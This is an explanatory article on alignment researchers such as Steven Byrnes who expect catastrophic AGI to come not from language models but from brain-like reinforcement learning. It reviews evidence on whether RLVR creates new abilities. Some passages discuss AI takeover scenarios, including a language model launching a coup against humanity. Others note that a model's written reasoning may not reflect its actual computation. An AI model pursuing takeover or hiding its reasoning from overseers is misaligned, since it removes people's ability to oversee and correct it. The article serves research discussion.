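# Alignment researchers who expect dangerous AGI, but not from language models

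## What the view claims and who holds it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could plan and carry out ambitious, unfamiliar projects without human help, as people can. AI alignment is the field that tries to ensure a powerful AI would have the goals its designers intended. Most alignment researchers now study large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and many of them expect AGI to grow out of these models. A minority think that language models will never become AGI, however much companies improve them, but that a different kind of AI will, perhaps one that learns the way the human brain does. They think this other kind could arrive within years or decades and could cause human extinction.

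Steven Byrnes has developed the position in most detail. He is an alignment researcher in Boston who trained as a physicist and now studies the brain's algorithms. Thane Ruthenis, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Cole Wyeth have argued for versions that differ from his in what they expect instead of language models and in how sure they are.

### Language models, AGI and superintelligence

A language model assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). It predicts the next token from the tokens so far and repeats this to write a whole answer, as Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*.

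Developers build a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model predicts text from an enormous collection, much of it from the internet, and developers repeatedly adjust its billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve those predictions. This is a form of imitation learning, because the model learns to continue a text as the people who write such texts would. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good replies. Next they use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. At first the scores came from human judgements about which of two replies was better. In 2025 developers added large-scale reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and coding puzzles. Andrej Karpathy, a founding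 member of OpenAI, called RLVR the major new training stage of that year (quoted in Willison, 2025). He noted that models trained this way develop strategies that look like reasoning to people, such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps. Finally, companies add software that lets the model search the web, run programs, keep notes and work on a task for hours.

The term "language model" now covers a big class of systems that may handle images, use tools and go through any amount of further training after pretraining. Byrnes (2025) uses it this way in *Foom & Doom 1*.

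Under Byrnes's demanding test, an AGI could write a business plan, found the company and grow it to a billion dollars of annual revenue without human help. Existing AI can do parts of that work, but people have to assign the parts and keep the project on track. Byrnes asks the reader to imagine humans who could likewise do only narrow parts of running a company and depended on angels to assign the tasks. Few people could pass the test alone, so the fair comparison is with groups of people, which is the one Byrnes makes.

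Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every domain. In Byrnes's example, a superintelligence might know nothing about cryptocurrency because its training never covered it, but after a day of reading and trying out code, it would be ahead of the world's experts. Because the standard is the ability to work things out, a system could store most of human knowledge and solve very hard problems that people set for it, and still fall short of AGI.

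### Two questions, four combinations of answers

People often confuse the question of whether language models will become AGI with the question of whether AGI is dangerous. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, describes a popular objection to worrying about AI, which says that language models can never be AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm (a new family of systems with a different basic method), so it is too far off to worry about. He rejects the last step, whether or not the first is true. All four combinations of answers to the two questions have defenders.

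| | AGI could be catastrophic | Fears of catastrophe are misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| **Language models lead to AGI** | Daniel Kokotajlo | Blaise Agüera y Arcas |
| **Language models do not lead to AGI** | Steven Byrnes | Yann LeCun |

Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents descended from today's language models take over AI research and superintelligence follows within months. Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, in a looser sense of the term than Byrnes's. Agüera y Arcas also co-wrote an essay that year arguing that fears of extinction from AI were overdone. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, has long held that human-level AI needs a different architecture. In April 2023 he debated AI risk on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of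 the founders of the alignment field. LeCun denied that matching an AI's objectives to human values is particularly difficult and told Yudkowsky to stop scaremongering, according to *Summaries of top forum posts (24th − 30th April 2023)* (2023).

People overlook Byrnes's cell of the table most often. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (Byrnes, 2023) gives two examples of writers who confused the question of whether language models will lead to AGI with the question of whether AGI is dangerous. Venkatesh Rao argued in some 7,000 words that a language model trained on internet data will not be a powerful agent, though an AI trained with a robot body could be. He took this to show that talk of extinction is foolish. Byrnes doubts that a body is necessary, but his main reply is that if it is, people will obviously build AIs with bodies sooner or later, and the argument about danger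 should then be about those. Sarah Constantin agreed that AGI is possible, that by default it kills everyone, and that instilling human values in it is hard or perhaps impossible. She denied only that it will come soon and by scaling up language models. She called her essay "Why I am not an AI doomer", but her premises put her in the same cell as Byrnes.

The table makes most people's answers look more definite than they are. Byrnes's impression, for instance, is that Yudkowsky is nearly certain that AI will kill everyone but only moderately confident that the AI will be a language model. Byrnes's own two answers also partly depend on each other. He wrote in 2023 that he would be slightly less worried if he believed scaled-up language models were sufficient for AGI. He explained in the comments under *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that he expects AGI to rely on reinforcement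 learning far more centrally than language models do, and that he thinks more reinforcement learning generally makes an AI less safe.

### The definition of 2023 and the correction of 2026

In the 2023 post, Byrnes asked what kind of algorithm "transformative AI", meaning AI that would radically change the world, will turn out to be. He sorted the possibilities into categories A to F. A and B are both language models, and A is the belief that the existing recipe needs only more data and computing power. C more broadly covers systems that resemble or involve language models. D covers other deep neural networks (those with many stacked layers). E covers neural networks that are not deep, where Byrnes puts the human brain, and F covers everything else.

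He gave A and B "pretty low weight", mainly for theoretical reasons. He also gave C low weight, but nervously, because such a broad category must include possibilities he had never thought of. He gave F negligible weight. He thought E was the likeliest, and suspected that he was the only full-time researcher on extinction risk from AI who thought so, or perhaps the only one who considered it at all.

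Byrnes defined an "LLM plateau-ist" as someone who thinks that systems in A and B, and usually C, will stop gaining in capability before they become transformative. Some people, including Byrnes, believe this because they have a theory of what transformative AI requires and think that language models are not built to meet those requirements. Others are unimpressed by the models they have seen and calculate that the world will run out of data or computing power before the models get good enough. Byrnes also allowed for a weaker version, in which language models keep improving, but so slowly that some other approach becomes transformative first.

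Byrnes works on aligning AI that learns from rewards and plans with a learned model of the world, which researchers call model-based reinforcement learning. Such an AI could fall into C, D or E of his scheme, and he thinks it matters little for safety which one. So even in his scheme, the distinction between language models and other AI is a proxy for how a system learns and comes to have goals.

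By June 2026 he regretted the word "plateau", a choice he called "born of sloppy thinking", and he added a note to the post comparing language models to chess engines. Stockfish 18, the 2026 version of a leading chess engine, easily beats Stockfish 17 from 2024, which easily beats Stockfish 16 from 2023. Chess engines show no sign of levelling off, and they are not going to take over the world. He wrote that he should have said that language models might or might not keep getting better at some things while always remaining bad at others, and that those others are important enough to keep the models from ever becoming transformative. One could still insist on calling this a plateau, since a chess engine would be stuck at 50% on a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia.

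Ruthenis (2025) had avoided the problem a year earlier, in *A Bear Case*, by declining to say that pretraining would plateau. He expected progress to continue, but along dimensions that would stop matching the intuitive sense of "getting generally smarter".

The correction makes the claim more accurate but also harder to refute. Any steep rise in performance would count against a predicted plateau, whereas only progress on the missing ability would count against a predicted permanent gap, and critics need to know what that ability is. Byrnes has never published a complete case. In 2023 he explained that if his ideas about what language models lack are right, spreading them could bring dangerous AI sooner. That is a coherent reason not to publish, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the theory directly. They can still check its consequences, because a language model that founded and ran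 a billion-dollar company without human help would refute him.

The chess analogy shows only that a system can improve without limit in one domain and gain nothing elsewhere, which nobody doubts. Stockfish has only ever played chess, but language models have moved into one domain after another. The dispute is about whether there is a fixed boundary that language models cannot cross.

### Three claims of different strength

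Someone who says that language models are "not the path to AGI" may mean any of three things.

The most modest claim is that language models will not themselves become AGI. All four researchers named above have doubted that they will, and Byrnes denies it outright. In *Foom & Doom 1* he writes that language models will not scale to superintelligence, even with images and sound, RLVR, or better surrounding software, "not soon, not ever". He adds that he could be wrong and does not want to discourage others from preparing for that case.

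A bolder claim is that language models also will not invent the new paradigm that does reach AGI. Someone can accept the modest claim and reject this one. A commenter on the 2023 post, for example, expected language models to level off only after helping people build something better, which would do the same in turn, and so on up to AGI. Byrnes instead expects language models to help with the invention in the way that programming tools and online paper archives do, with humans doing most of the real work. In June 2026 he wrote that the bolder claim matters for predicting when AGI will come, but hardly at all for the technical problem of aligning it.

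The boldest claim is that AGI will not contain a language model even as a component. Byrnes leans toward this claim because the AGI he imagines learns from scratch, but he is less confident in it than in the modest claim. The nervousness he expressed about category C was about this claim. Ruthenis does not make it. He writes that the approach that succeeds may be a completely new one that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, or "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture".

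If AGI arrives in 2032 as a language model with one changed part, Ruthenis will have been right that no method known in 2025 was enough, but the researchers who spent those years studying language models will have been studying nearly the right thing. Another commenter on the 2023 post agreed that a language model built on the transformer, the network design that most language models use, would never reach AGI, but thought that one with a different architecture or training process would. The commenter expected AGI to be "not too different" from what companies already deployed, and feared that various people already knew most of what is needed to build it.

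Alexander offers a way to treat the difference between today's models and their successor as a matter of degree. He arranges the discoveries behind today's models like an evolutionary tree: neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. The further back the successor branches off, the less it has in common with today's models. A system that splits from Claude at 2024 is closely related to it, while one that shares only the neural networks of the 1950s is a very different kind of system. Byrnes's brain-like AGI is closer to the 1950s end.

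### Hard cases

Hybrid systems are the hardest cases for the definition. Someone might discover part of a brain-like learning algorithm and attach it to an existing language model instead of building an AGI from scratch. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* thought this quite likely, because early, weak versions of a new paradigm would be most useful in combination with language models. The commenter added that developers could give the new algorithm far more imitation learning than a human brain gets, and suggested 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) on the best available data, about five times the computation used for GPT-4. Byrnes's category C seems to cover such hybrids, but he describes plateau-ists as only "usually" including C in their denial, which leaves open whether a hybrid counts as a language model. A more useful test is which part performs the tasks that language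 models supposedly cannot. The sceptic was right about language models if the new algorithm figures out how to run the company and only looks up information in the language model, but wrong if a pretrained model does the figuring out and the new part only improves its memory.

Much the same applies to a model whose weights keep changing after its release. Today's models mostly keep the weights they had when training ended, and Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that imitation cannot teach a system to go on learning as people do. Commenters objected that he defines "continual learning" too narrowly. One of them pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, a method published in February 2026 by the company Sakana, which turns a document into a small set of extra weights that a model can use immediately. Byrnes uses "language model" broadly enough that a pretrained model with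 such additions still counts as one. If a pretrained text predictor with updating weights grows into AGI, his claim about language models will therefore be wrong, and he could not defend it by calling the system something else.

A third kind of case is a language model that kills everyone without being superintelligent, which the sceptical claim does not rule out even if it is true. Byrnes admitted in April 2023 that he had first considered this possibility only the month before. He still held his theoretical beliefs about what language models lack, but he had become less certain that a model with those deficiencies would be too weak to launch a successful coup against humanity. He thought it would not happen, but he did not want to argue against people preparing for it. His position was the same in June 2026, when he said that he would bet against it but that it was "hard to be sure". Scepticism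 about language models, as Byrnes, its most thorough defender, holds it, is therefore a claim about where superintelligence will come from and does not imply that language models are harmless.

The sharpest challenge to the definition came that same month, from a reader who thought "LLM" had become the wrong label. The reader argued that nobody serious expects a pure text predictor to become AGI, and that the obvious route is a text predictor plus an enormous and diverse set of reinforcement learning tasks, including long ones that demand conceptual reasoning. The reader's impression was that reinforcement learning took up about 20% of the computation used to train AI agents, and that the share might rise to 80% or 95%. The reader asked why the argument should still rest on the limits of text prediction at that point.

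Byrnes replied that in 2026 the term "language model" includes RLVR, so anyone who talks about future progress in language models is talking about more and better RLVR, along with more data and larger models. He readily accepted that he disagrees with anyone who thinks enough of the right RLVR tasks will produce an AI able to take over the world.

This clarifies Byrnes's claim but doesn't fully answer the objection. In 2023 he wrote that he had come to believe reinforcement learning was necessary for dangerous capabilities, and that the human-feedback training of the time did not count because it was "just a fine-tuning step", whereas reinforcement learning is central in the brain. A model that got 95% of its training computation from reinforcement learning would look much less like a text predictor with a finishing step. *Lecture 5* of Lambert's course repeats LeCun's old comparison of training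 to a cake, in which pretraining is the cake, fine-tuning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry, but adds that with agents, reinforcement learning may no longer be a small share of the computation. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), Byrnes argues that computation is the wrong measure and that the models' abilities still come mainly from imitation. The label is accurate only if he is right about this.

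### Who holds the view

Byrnes began writing about alignment in 2019, when OpenAI had just released GPT-2. Some of his earliest posts considered what would happen if its successors became dangerous, though he had no strong opinion on whether they would. He came to doubt that they would as he read about the brain, where reinforcement learning seemed to him to do far more than it does in language models. He now expects "brain-like AGI", AGI built on the learning principles of the human brain, probably within 5 to 25 years, though he insists that nobody knows. He thinks it will probably kill everyone. People often assume that he is enthusiastic about it, but he compares himself to someone who works on earthquake safety, preparing for an earthquake that is coming whether people like it or not.

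Ruthenis published *A Bear Case* in March 2025. He also expects disaster, and a faster one, writing that by default everyone will die within a year of the breakthrough. His guess for the date was similar, probably in the 2030s and roughly 5 to 15 years away. Unlike Byrnes, he has no favourite successor. He thinks it might come from a major laboratory or a start-up, and might be a large or small departure. He presented his forecast as a baseline to which he was "not fully committed", and listed developments that would make him give it up.

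Benson-Tilsen used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and has since turned to the genetics of human intelligence. His version of the view is the most cautious. In a published dialogue with the alignment researcher Abram Demski in July 2025, he argued mainly against confidence that AGI is only a few years off. He thinks the performance of language models is weak evidence that they have the creative capacity people used to come up with the ideas that the models reproduce.

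Wyeth works in the mathematical theory of ideal agents, known as universal artificial intelligence, and has tried to get its researchers talking with cognitive scientists. In early 2025 he was among the doubters, and Ruthenis credits him with an image that *A Bear Case* relies on, in which language models are competent at scattered points and in a small neighbourhood around each, but the neighbourhoods don't connect. Wyeth expressed his scepticism in forum posts, which he treats as a different kind of writing from his academic papers. He holds the papers to the standard that he could stand by nearly all their main claims in ten years.

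Better-known critics of language models share Byrnes's doubts about them but not his view of the danger. He calls LeCun, Richard Sutton, Melanie Mitchell and Gary Marcus his "strange bedfellows", and they disagree with him and with one another about how dangerous AGI would be. LeCun still dismissed the danger in October 2024, when he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the notion of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S.". He has since left Meta to build a company around an alternative to language models. Mitchell, who studies analogy and abstraction at the Santa Fe Institute, argued alongside LeCun in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, against the motion that AI research poses an existential threat.

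Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is harder to classify. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and he campaigns for regulation, but he worries mainly about misuse and unreliable systems and has rated human extinction as unlikely. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is the closest of the four to Byrnes on how AGI will learn, since he too thinks it will learn from its own experience and not from human text. He is the furthest from Byrnes on what should happen next, and the two could agree about nearly every technical fact and still want opposite outcomes. Sutton thinks that AI will eventually succeed humans as the leading form of intelligence, and he said in a September 2025 interview that people could take pride in this.

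The position is rare within the safety field. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimated that probably more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth, continuous path to superintelligence. He included nearly everyone at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with the staff of the main policy institutes and funders. The estimate is his impression, not a survey result, and the only evidence close to data is an anecdote about the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. He scrolled past 20 posts there before he found one that was neither about today's language models nor based on the premise that they will grow into superintelligence.

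The figure also combines two groups, as Byrnes partly acknowledges. Some of these researchers expect language models to reach AGI. Others say, if asked, that an important change of method may well come first, but answer every other question as if it won't. Byrnes had noticed the same thing in 2023, when people who claimed to give 50% or more to possibilities outside category C talked and worked as though A were the only one. He offered a charitable explanation, that they focused on the language-model scenario because it is more urgent and easier to work on, and an uncharitable one, that they did not believe what they claimed. A critic who commented on *Foom & Doom 1* fits neither group well. This critic had no strong conviction that language models would reach superintelligence and said that little in their outlook depended on it, but still expected a slower, more gradual transition than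 Byrnes does, whether under the old paradigm or a new one.

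## The argument that language models mostly imitate

In July 2026, Byrnes argued that a finished language model owes its abilities to imitation learning and RLVR, but far more to imitation, in which he includes both pretraining and later fine-tuning on good examples. So a model should be most competent where there is plenty of human data and human concepts to learn from. RLVR should also make it competent where a program can check the answers. Software debugging meets both conditions, and models are very good at it. Byrnes says "the jury is out" on domains where a program can check answers but which lie far from anything people have thought about, because he recalls no demonstration that models can master them. He has heard many people assume that models eventually will, as long as the rewards exist.

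This conclusion is weaker than his belief that language models will never match people at figuring things out, so the imitation argument can be only part of the support for that belief. He restated the belief in the comments without defending it. He does treat RLVR as significant, but much less so than imitation, comparing RLVR to an elephant in the room and imitation to Mount Everest.

To compare how much imitation and RLVR contribute, Byrnes imagines a task that random text would solve with probability 10^-100. Imitation raises the chance to 0.1%, and RLVR raises it to 90%. If each doubling of the chance counts as one bit, imitation contributes 322 bits and RLVR 10. The figures are invented, and the measure almost automatically gives imitation the larger share, because many of its doublings are needed just to produce intelligible text. RLVR's ten doublings turn a model that fails 999 times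 in 1,000 into one that succeeds 90% of the time.

### How much information each kind of training supplies

Pretraining corrects the model at every token. Each correction can carry up to log₂V bits, where V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, or about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. In RLVR, an attempt may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and in the simplest case it receives a single pass-or-fail verdict, which carries at most one bit.

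Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applies this to long tasks in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. He estimates that the model may get less than one bit of information per million tokens it generates, and roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computation as in pretraining. Byrnes gives a milder illustration, in which RLVR takes half of all training computation and might supply 0.01% of the information. The ratio of information to computation gets worse as companies train models on longer projects, since a month-long project with a single verdict at the end would yield only one bit.

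The verdict on an attempt usually carries less than one bit, because it carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a verdict carries about 0.011 bits on average. If the model never succeeds, there is no success to reinforce.

Ord warns that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that training may not reach them. Pretraining could fall much further short of its limit than RLVR does, because many of its corrections concern which of two near-synonyms an author happened to choose.

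Byrnes also concluded that, unless the learning rates differ drastically, RLVR should account for about 0.01% of the changes to the model's weights. A commenter objected that when an attempt succeeds, training raises the probability of every token in it, so a single success signal can change the weights in as many places as a long passage of pretraining text. The commenter partly withdrew the objection after realising that Byrnes was counting per attempt, not per token. A colleague then pointed Byrnes to research suggesting that training after the pretraining stage changes a model little overall. This fits his view but doesn't settle the question, because small changes to a large model's weights can produce a large change in its behaviour.

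### Why a little information can go a long way

Another commenter thought that the comparison measured the wrong thing. Pretraining fills a model with facts such as which pastry a bakery is known for, while RLVR may mostly adjust its general methods of reasoning and its goals. Those adjustments could take up very little information (a reinforcement learning program fits in about 500 lines of Python) and still matter more than all the trivia. Byrnes agreed that the pastry fact is trivia, but not that everything learned in pretraining is. A model trained only to predict text will continue "I'm cold" with something about putting on a coat, which is already close to pursuing a goal.

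Beren Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), published two days after Byrnes's post, gives the best explanation of how RLVR works with so few bits. Millidge had at first accepted reasoning like Ord's, but then found it hard to reconcile with the fact that RLVR often produces strong gains in as few as ten training steps, while ten steps of pretraining achieve basically nothing. Millidge argues that the two kinds of training supply information about different things. Pretraining's bits concern every next word, and few of those words decide whether the model succeeds at a given task, whereas RLVR's pass-or-fail verdict concerns only that success. Pretraining contains the same signal, but corrections about everything else outweigh it.

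According to the same account, RLVR can teach a task that lies a few bits away from what the model already does, but it could never teach a model language from scratch. Developers therefore add a stage called mid-training, in which the model imitates more examples, chosen to resemble the tasks to come, until at least some of its attempts succeed. The gains from RLVR are also narrow, and performance on other tasks changes little or drops slightly. Byrnes recommended the post as a complement to his own, and it supports him on these points.

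Millidge's view of generalisation is less helpful to him. Millidge writes that "RL does not magically generalize far, but neither does pretraining," and argues that pretraining only appears to generalise because predicting text involves a huge variety of small tasks. If so, RLVR on a broad enough set of tasks might also produce broad ability, which is roughly what the reader who objected to the label "LLM" in June 2026 expected.

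One piece of Millidge's evidence is in dispute. He says that repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, and infers that the difference must come from the training objective. *RL in Name Only?* reports that repeated fine-tuning of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models did about as well as a standard reinforcement learning method on school mathematics and number puzzles. But its fine-tuning also used the failed attempts, so both findings could be right if much of the benefit comes from learning what to avoid.

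Another objection is that companies would not put so much computation into RLVR if it were so inefficient. If laboratories use a fifth of their training computation for RLVR (a common guess, which nobody outside can confirm) and divide computation sensibly, the last unit used for RLVR must be worth as much as the last unit used for pretraining. Byrnes replied that RLVR makes a small change that happens to improve the things companies care about, and that they know no more efficient way to get it. They can copy the reasoning of a better model where one exists, but the company with the best model has no better model to copy. A commenter added that pretraining has steeply diminishing returns, so that ten times the computation removes only about 11% of the error that can still be reduced. These replies succeed because the division of computation reflects what the next unit of each kind of training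 is worth, while Byrnes's claim is about where the existing abilities came from. But they also imply that the balance could shift toward RLVR if companies keep adding it while pretraining yields less and less.

### A solution in twenty steps

Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and a model before RLVR gets each step right 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of solving the problem is 0.1^20, or 10^-20. At a million attempts per second, one success would take about three million years on average. If RLVR raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the chance of solving the problem becomes 0.95^20, or about 36%.

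In Byrnes's example, testers would report that the first model could not solve the problem at all and that the second solved it routinely. Such reports do not persuade him that RLVR creates new abilities, because the first model already knew every step. He does not think that taking known steps more reliably is a "genuinely new solution pathway".

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use the same arithmetic but reach the opposite verdict. In their example, five steps at 30% each succeed about 0.24% of the time, and five steps at 70% succeed about 17% of the time. They call this increase a new capability. To test the idea, they invented systems of algebra that could not have appeared in pretraining data. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on problems that chained two to five operations. Of the problems that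 a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight, and the average success rate on those was about 60%.

Much of this disagreement is about what "new" means. The experiment resolves a practical worry about how RLVR could improve a 20-step solution that never occurs. RLVR can train the steps on shorter problems, where the model sometimes succeeds, and the long solutions follow. A model that chains familiar steps reliably enough may then reach results that no person has reached, because people also run out of patience and make mistakes. But the arithmetic gives no reason to expect a kind of step that nobody has taken before. Byrnes's argument therefore depends on the claim that going far beyond human knowledge requires such steps, which his July post does not argue for.

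### What the experiments found

Researchers try to determine whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or sharpens existing ones by letting models attempt each problem many times. They compare the trained model with the base model, which is the model before RLVR, on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If RLVR only made a model more reliable, the trained model should be well ahead of the base model at k = 1 and lose its lead as k grows.

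In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern when they compared open models, mostly of 7 to 32 billion parameters (weights), on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RLVR-trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts per problem. Few of its late successes seem to have been lucky guesses. When the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. They also reported that the base model assigned high probability to the RLVR-trained model's answers, though that test used only two problems.

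By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, stayed clearly above its base model as k grew. Yue and colleagues conclude that copying a teacher can add new patterns of reasoning, while RLVR as currently practised does not. This supports Byrnes less than it might, because DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Byrnes himself credits RLVR when one company's model copies reasoning that another company's model developed through RLVR.

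Yue and colleagues thought that longer training might change the result. The same year, in *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and reported that it solved problems that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the gains as real on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar ones, with plateaus on others. Byrnes is open to *ProRL*'s claim but does not think the paper proved it. Its graphs stop at 256 attempts, too few to distinguish a base model with a 10^-20 chance of success from one with no chance.

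In 2026 several groups found gains that the original result had hidden. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that RLVR typically makes about eight attempts at each training problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts, so more practice on it can't raise pass@256. It can only make the model's answers more alike, which leaves it unable to solve some other problems. They followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through ordinary RLVR and found that it became able to solve some problems it had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. They then designed a method that concentrates training on problems with no successes yet, where the model can learn only from its failures. On the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics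 competition, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, the new method matched the base model or barely beat it.

Tool use may be another exception. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model a search tool and questions that needed two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the model solved five questions out of 100 after reinforcement learning that it couldn't solve before, and lost one. On mathematics without tools, which the training had left out, it gained three and lost three. They call the first result a genuine expansion, but a split at least as lopsided as five to one would occur by chance about one time in five. Their comparison with imitation gives stronger evidence. The reinforcement-trained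 model solved nine questions that a copy fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same training questions couldn't, and missed one that the copy solved. The copy also did worse than the base model, so imitation does not always widen what a model can do. Even so, they explain the gain from reinforcement learning as a shift towards strategies the base model already had.

The two latest studies come closer to Byrnes's view. In *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether cleverer ways of searching through a base model's answers could replace RLVR. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mathematics benchmark, none of 24 search and sampling methods matched RLVR at up to four attempts, but 13 did at sixteen. They conclude that much of the gain from RLVR comes from finding good answers sooner, at least under the training recipe they studied.

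Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked at individual tokens. They took a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model and a version trained with RLVR, and let the base model write answers to 120 AIME problems. Wherever the two models' first choices of token differed, they substituted the trained model's choice. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet it recovered 90.5% of the improvement from RLVR. Merely forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35%. A separate run with many more attempts gave these results:

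| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RLVR | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

So few substitutions suggest that RLVR mostly taught the model which step to take next at certain points in its reasoning. Byrnes had already adopted this view as his default, based on a 2025 study by Venhoff and colleagues. But the figure of 4% of tokens understates the effect on the reasoning, because each borrowed token changes everything the base model writes after it. The answers also nearly doubled in length. The choices are also hard to reproduce with a rule. When the researchers made the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its score fell from 10% to 4.5%.

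Zhang and colleagues also weakened one piece of Byrnes's evidence. He had cited a 2025 result by Karan and Du, who found that a special method of sampling from a base model could rival RLVR. In the new tests, the method helped a little on easier mathematics, where RLVR still led by about 8 to 12 points, and gave no consistent gain on AIME problems.

For small models and short training runs, the evidence favours sharpening, with some modest expansions when researchers train for them. It is unknown how far this applies to the leading models, because Wang and colleagues trained for 100 steps and Chen and colleagues for 140, on models far smaller than those companies sell. Byrnes admits that the studies he cites have this weakness.

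### What readable reasoning indicates

Byrnes has another argument that does apply to the leading models, because it relies on text that anyone can read when companies publish it. Before answering, these models reason through the problem in a long text called a chain of thought. Imitation makes that text resemble human writing. RLVR usually scores only the final answer, so the reward does not keep the text readable, and with enough training it should drift towards whatever helps the model most. Byrnes quotes Karpathy's remark that you can tell reinforcement learning has worked properly when models stop thinking in English. A chain of thought that RLVR had completely reshaped might look like random tokens from a dozen languages. Real ones are sometimes odd but mostly legible, so Byrnes infers that RLVR has not yet changed the models very much.

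Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, reasons in the other direction. On a podcast recorded in December 2025, he argued that chains of thought are readable because the models' abilities come mostly from imitation. The two inferences are compatible, but anyone who infers readability from Byrnes's claim about imitation cannot then count it as new evidence for that claim.

The weak point is the assumption that a transformed mind would write strangely. A commenter observed that mathematicians and Go players often describe in ordinary terms insights that began as wordless hunches. A model's text might likewise stay readable even if the computation behind it changed substantially. There is some evidence that a model's written reasoning can diverge from its computation. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding only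 final answers does not ensure that the written reasoning produces those answers. Other commenters suggested that English may be an efficient medium for reasoning, or that the transformer pushes models to carry their intermediate results in words. On either view, text would remain readable after a great deal of RLVR.

Byrnes replied that he was ruling out only a total transformation. He compared a teenager in a first course on number theory with the same person many years later, at the research frontier. The teenager would not understand the adult's notes, even the parts written in words. RLVR has not produced a comparable gap between a model's early and late writing. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks RLVR has built a new mind on top of the old one. It is weak evidence against smaller changes, and a small change to how a model chooses its next step could still matter enormously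 over a long task.

### The route past human knowledge

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess and Go through reinforcement learning, playing against itself with no human games to copy. Within 72 hours, it had surpassed the knowledge people had built up over centuries. Byrnes uses it to illustrate what we would see if language models got most of their abilities from RLVR. He says they instead absorb human knowledge by imitation, and RLVR adjusts it a little at the end.

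Critics answered that Go is a poor guide to most subjects. Its rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games, and every game ends with a clear winner. Research and business have slow and ambiguous feedback, so AlphaZero's success does not show that reinforcement learning could do the same there. Byrnes accepted that this might be obvious and said it strengthened his point. He argued that if nobody expects RLVR to build a vast body of new knowledge, then the vast knowledge models already have must have come from imitation.

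AlphaZero's training also provided more information than RLVR does. A reader's comment on Dwarkesh Patel's website explains the difference using AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo. The program searched ahead to find better moves than its network would have picked alone, and the network then learned to predict the results of that search. This gave it hundreds of bits of information per game, instead of the one bit it would have received from the win or loss alone. In a sense, it learned by imitating an improved version of itself.

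This makes the last step of Byrnes's argument harder to defend. Imitation keeps a learner near human knowledge only if it imitates humans. A company could let a model work on a problem for a long time, with hints or many attempts, then keep the solutions that pass a check and train the next model to produce them directly. One commenter believes that laboratories already do this kind of thing. Each round might add only a small step, as Millidge's account would suggest, but the next round would start from there. Such a loop is most likely to work in mathematics, because computers can check proofs, and the mathematical discoveries that AI systems made in 2026 are an obvious test. In a field where nobody can check an idea for years, the loop would have far fewer checked solutions to train on.

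## The argument that a language model cannot keep learning

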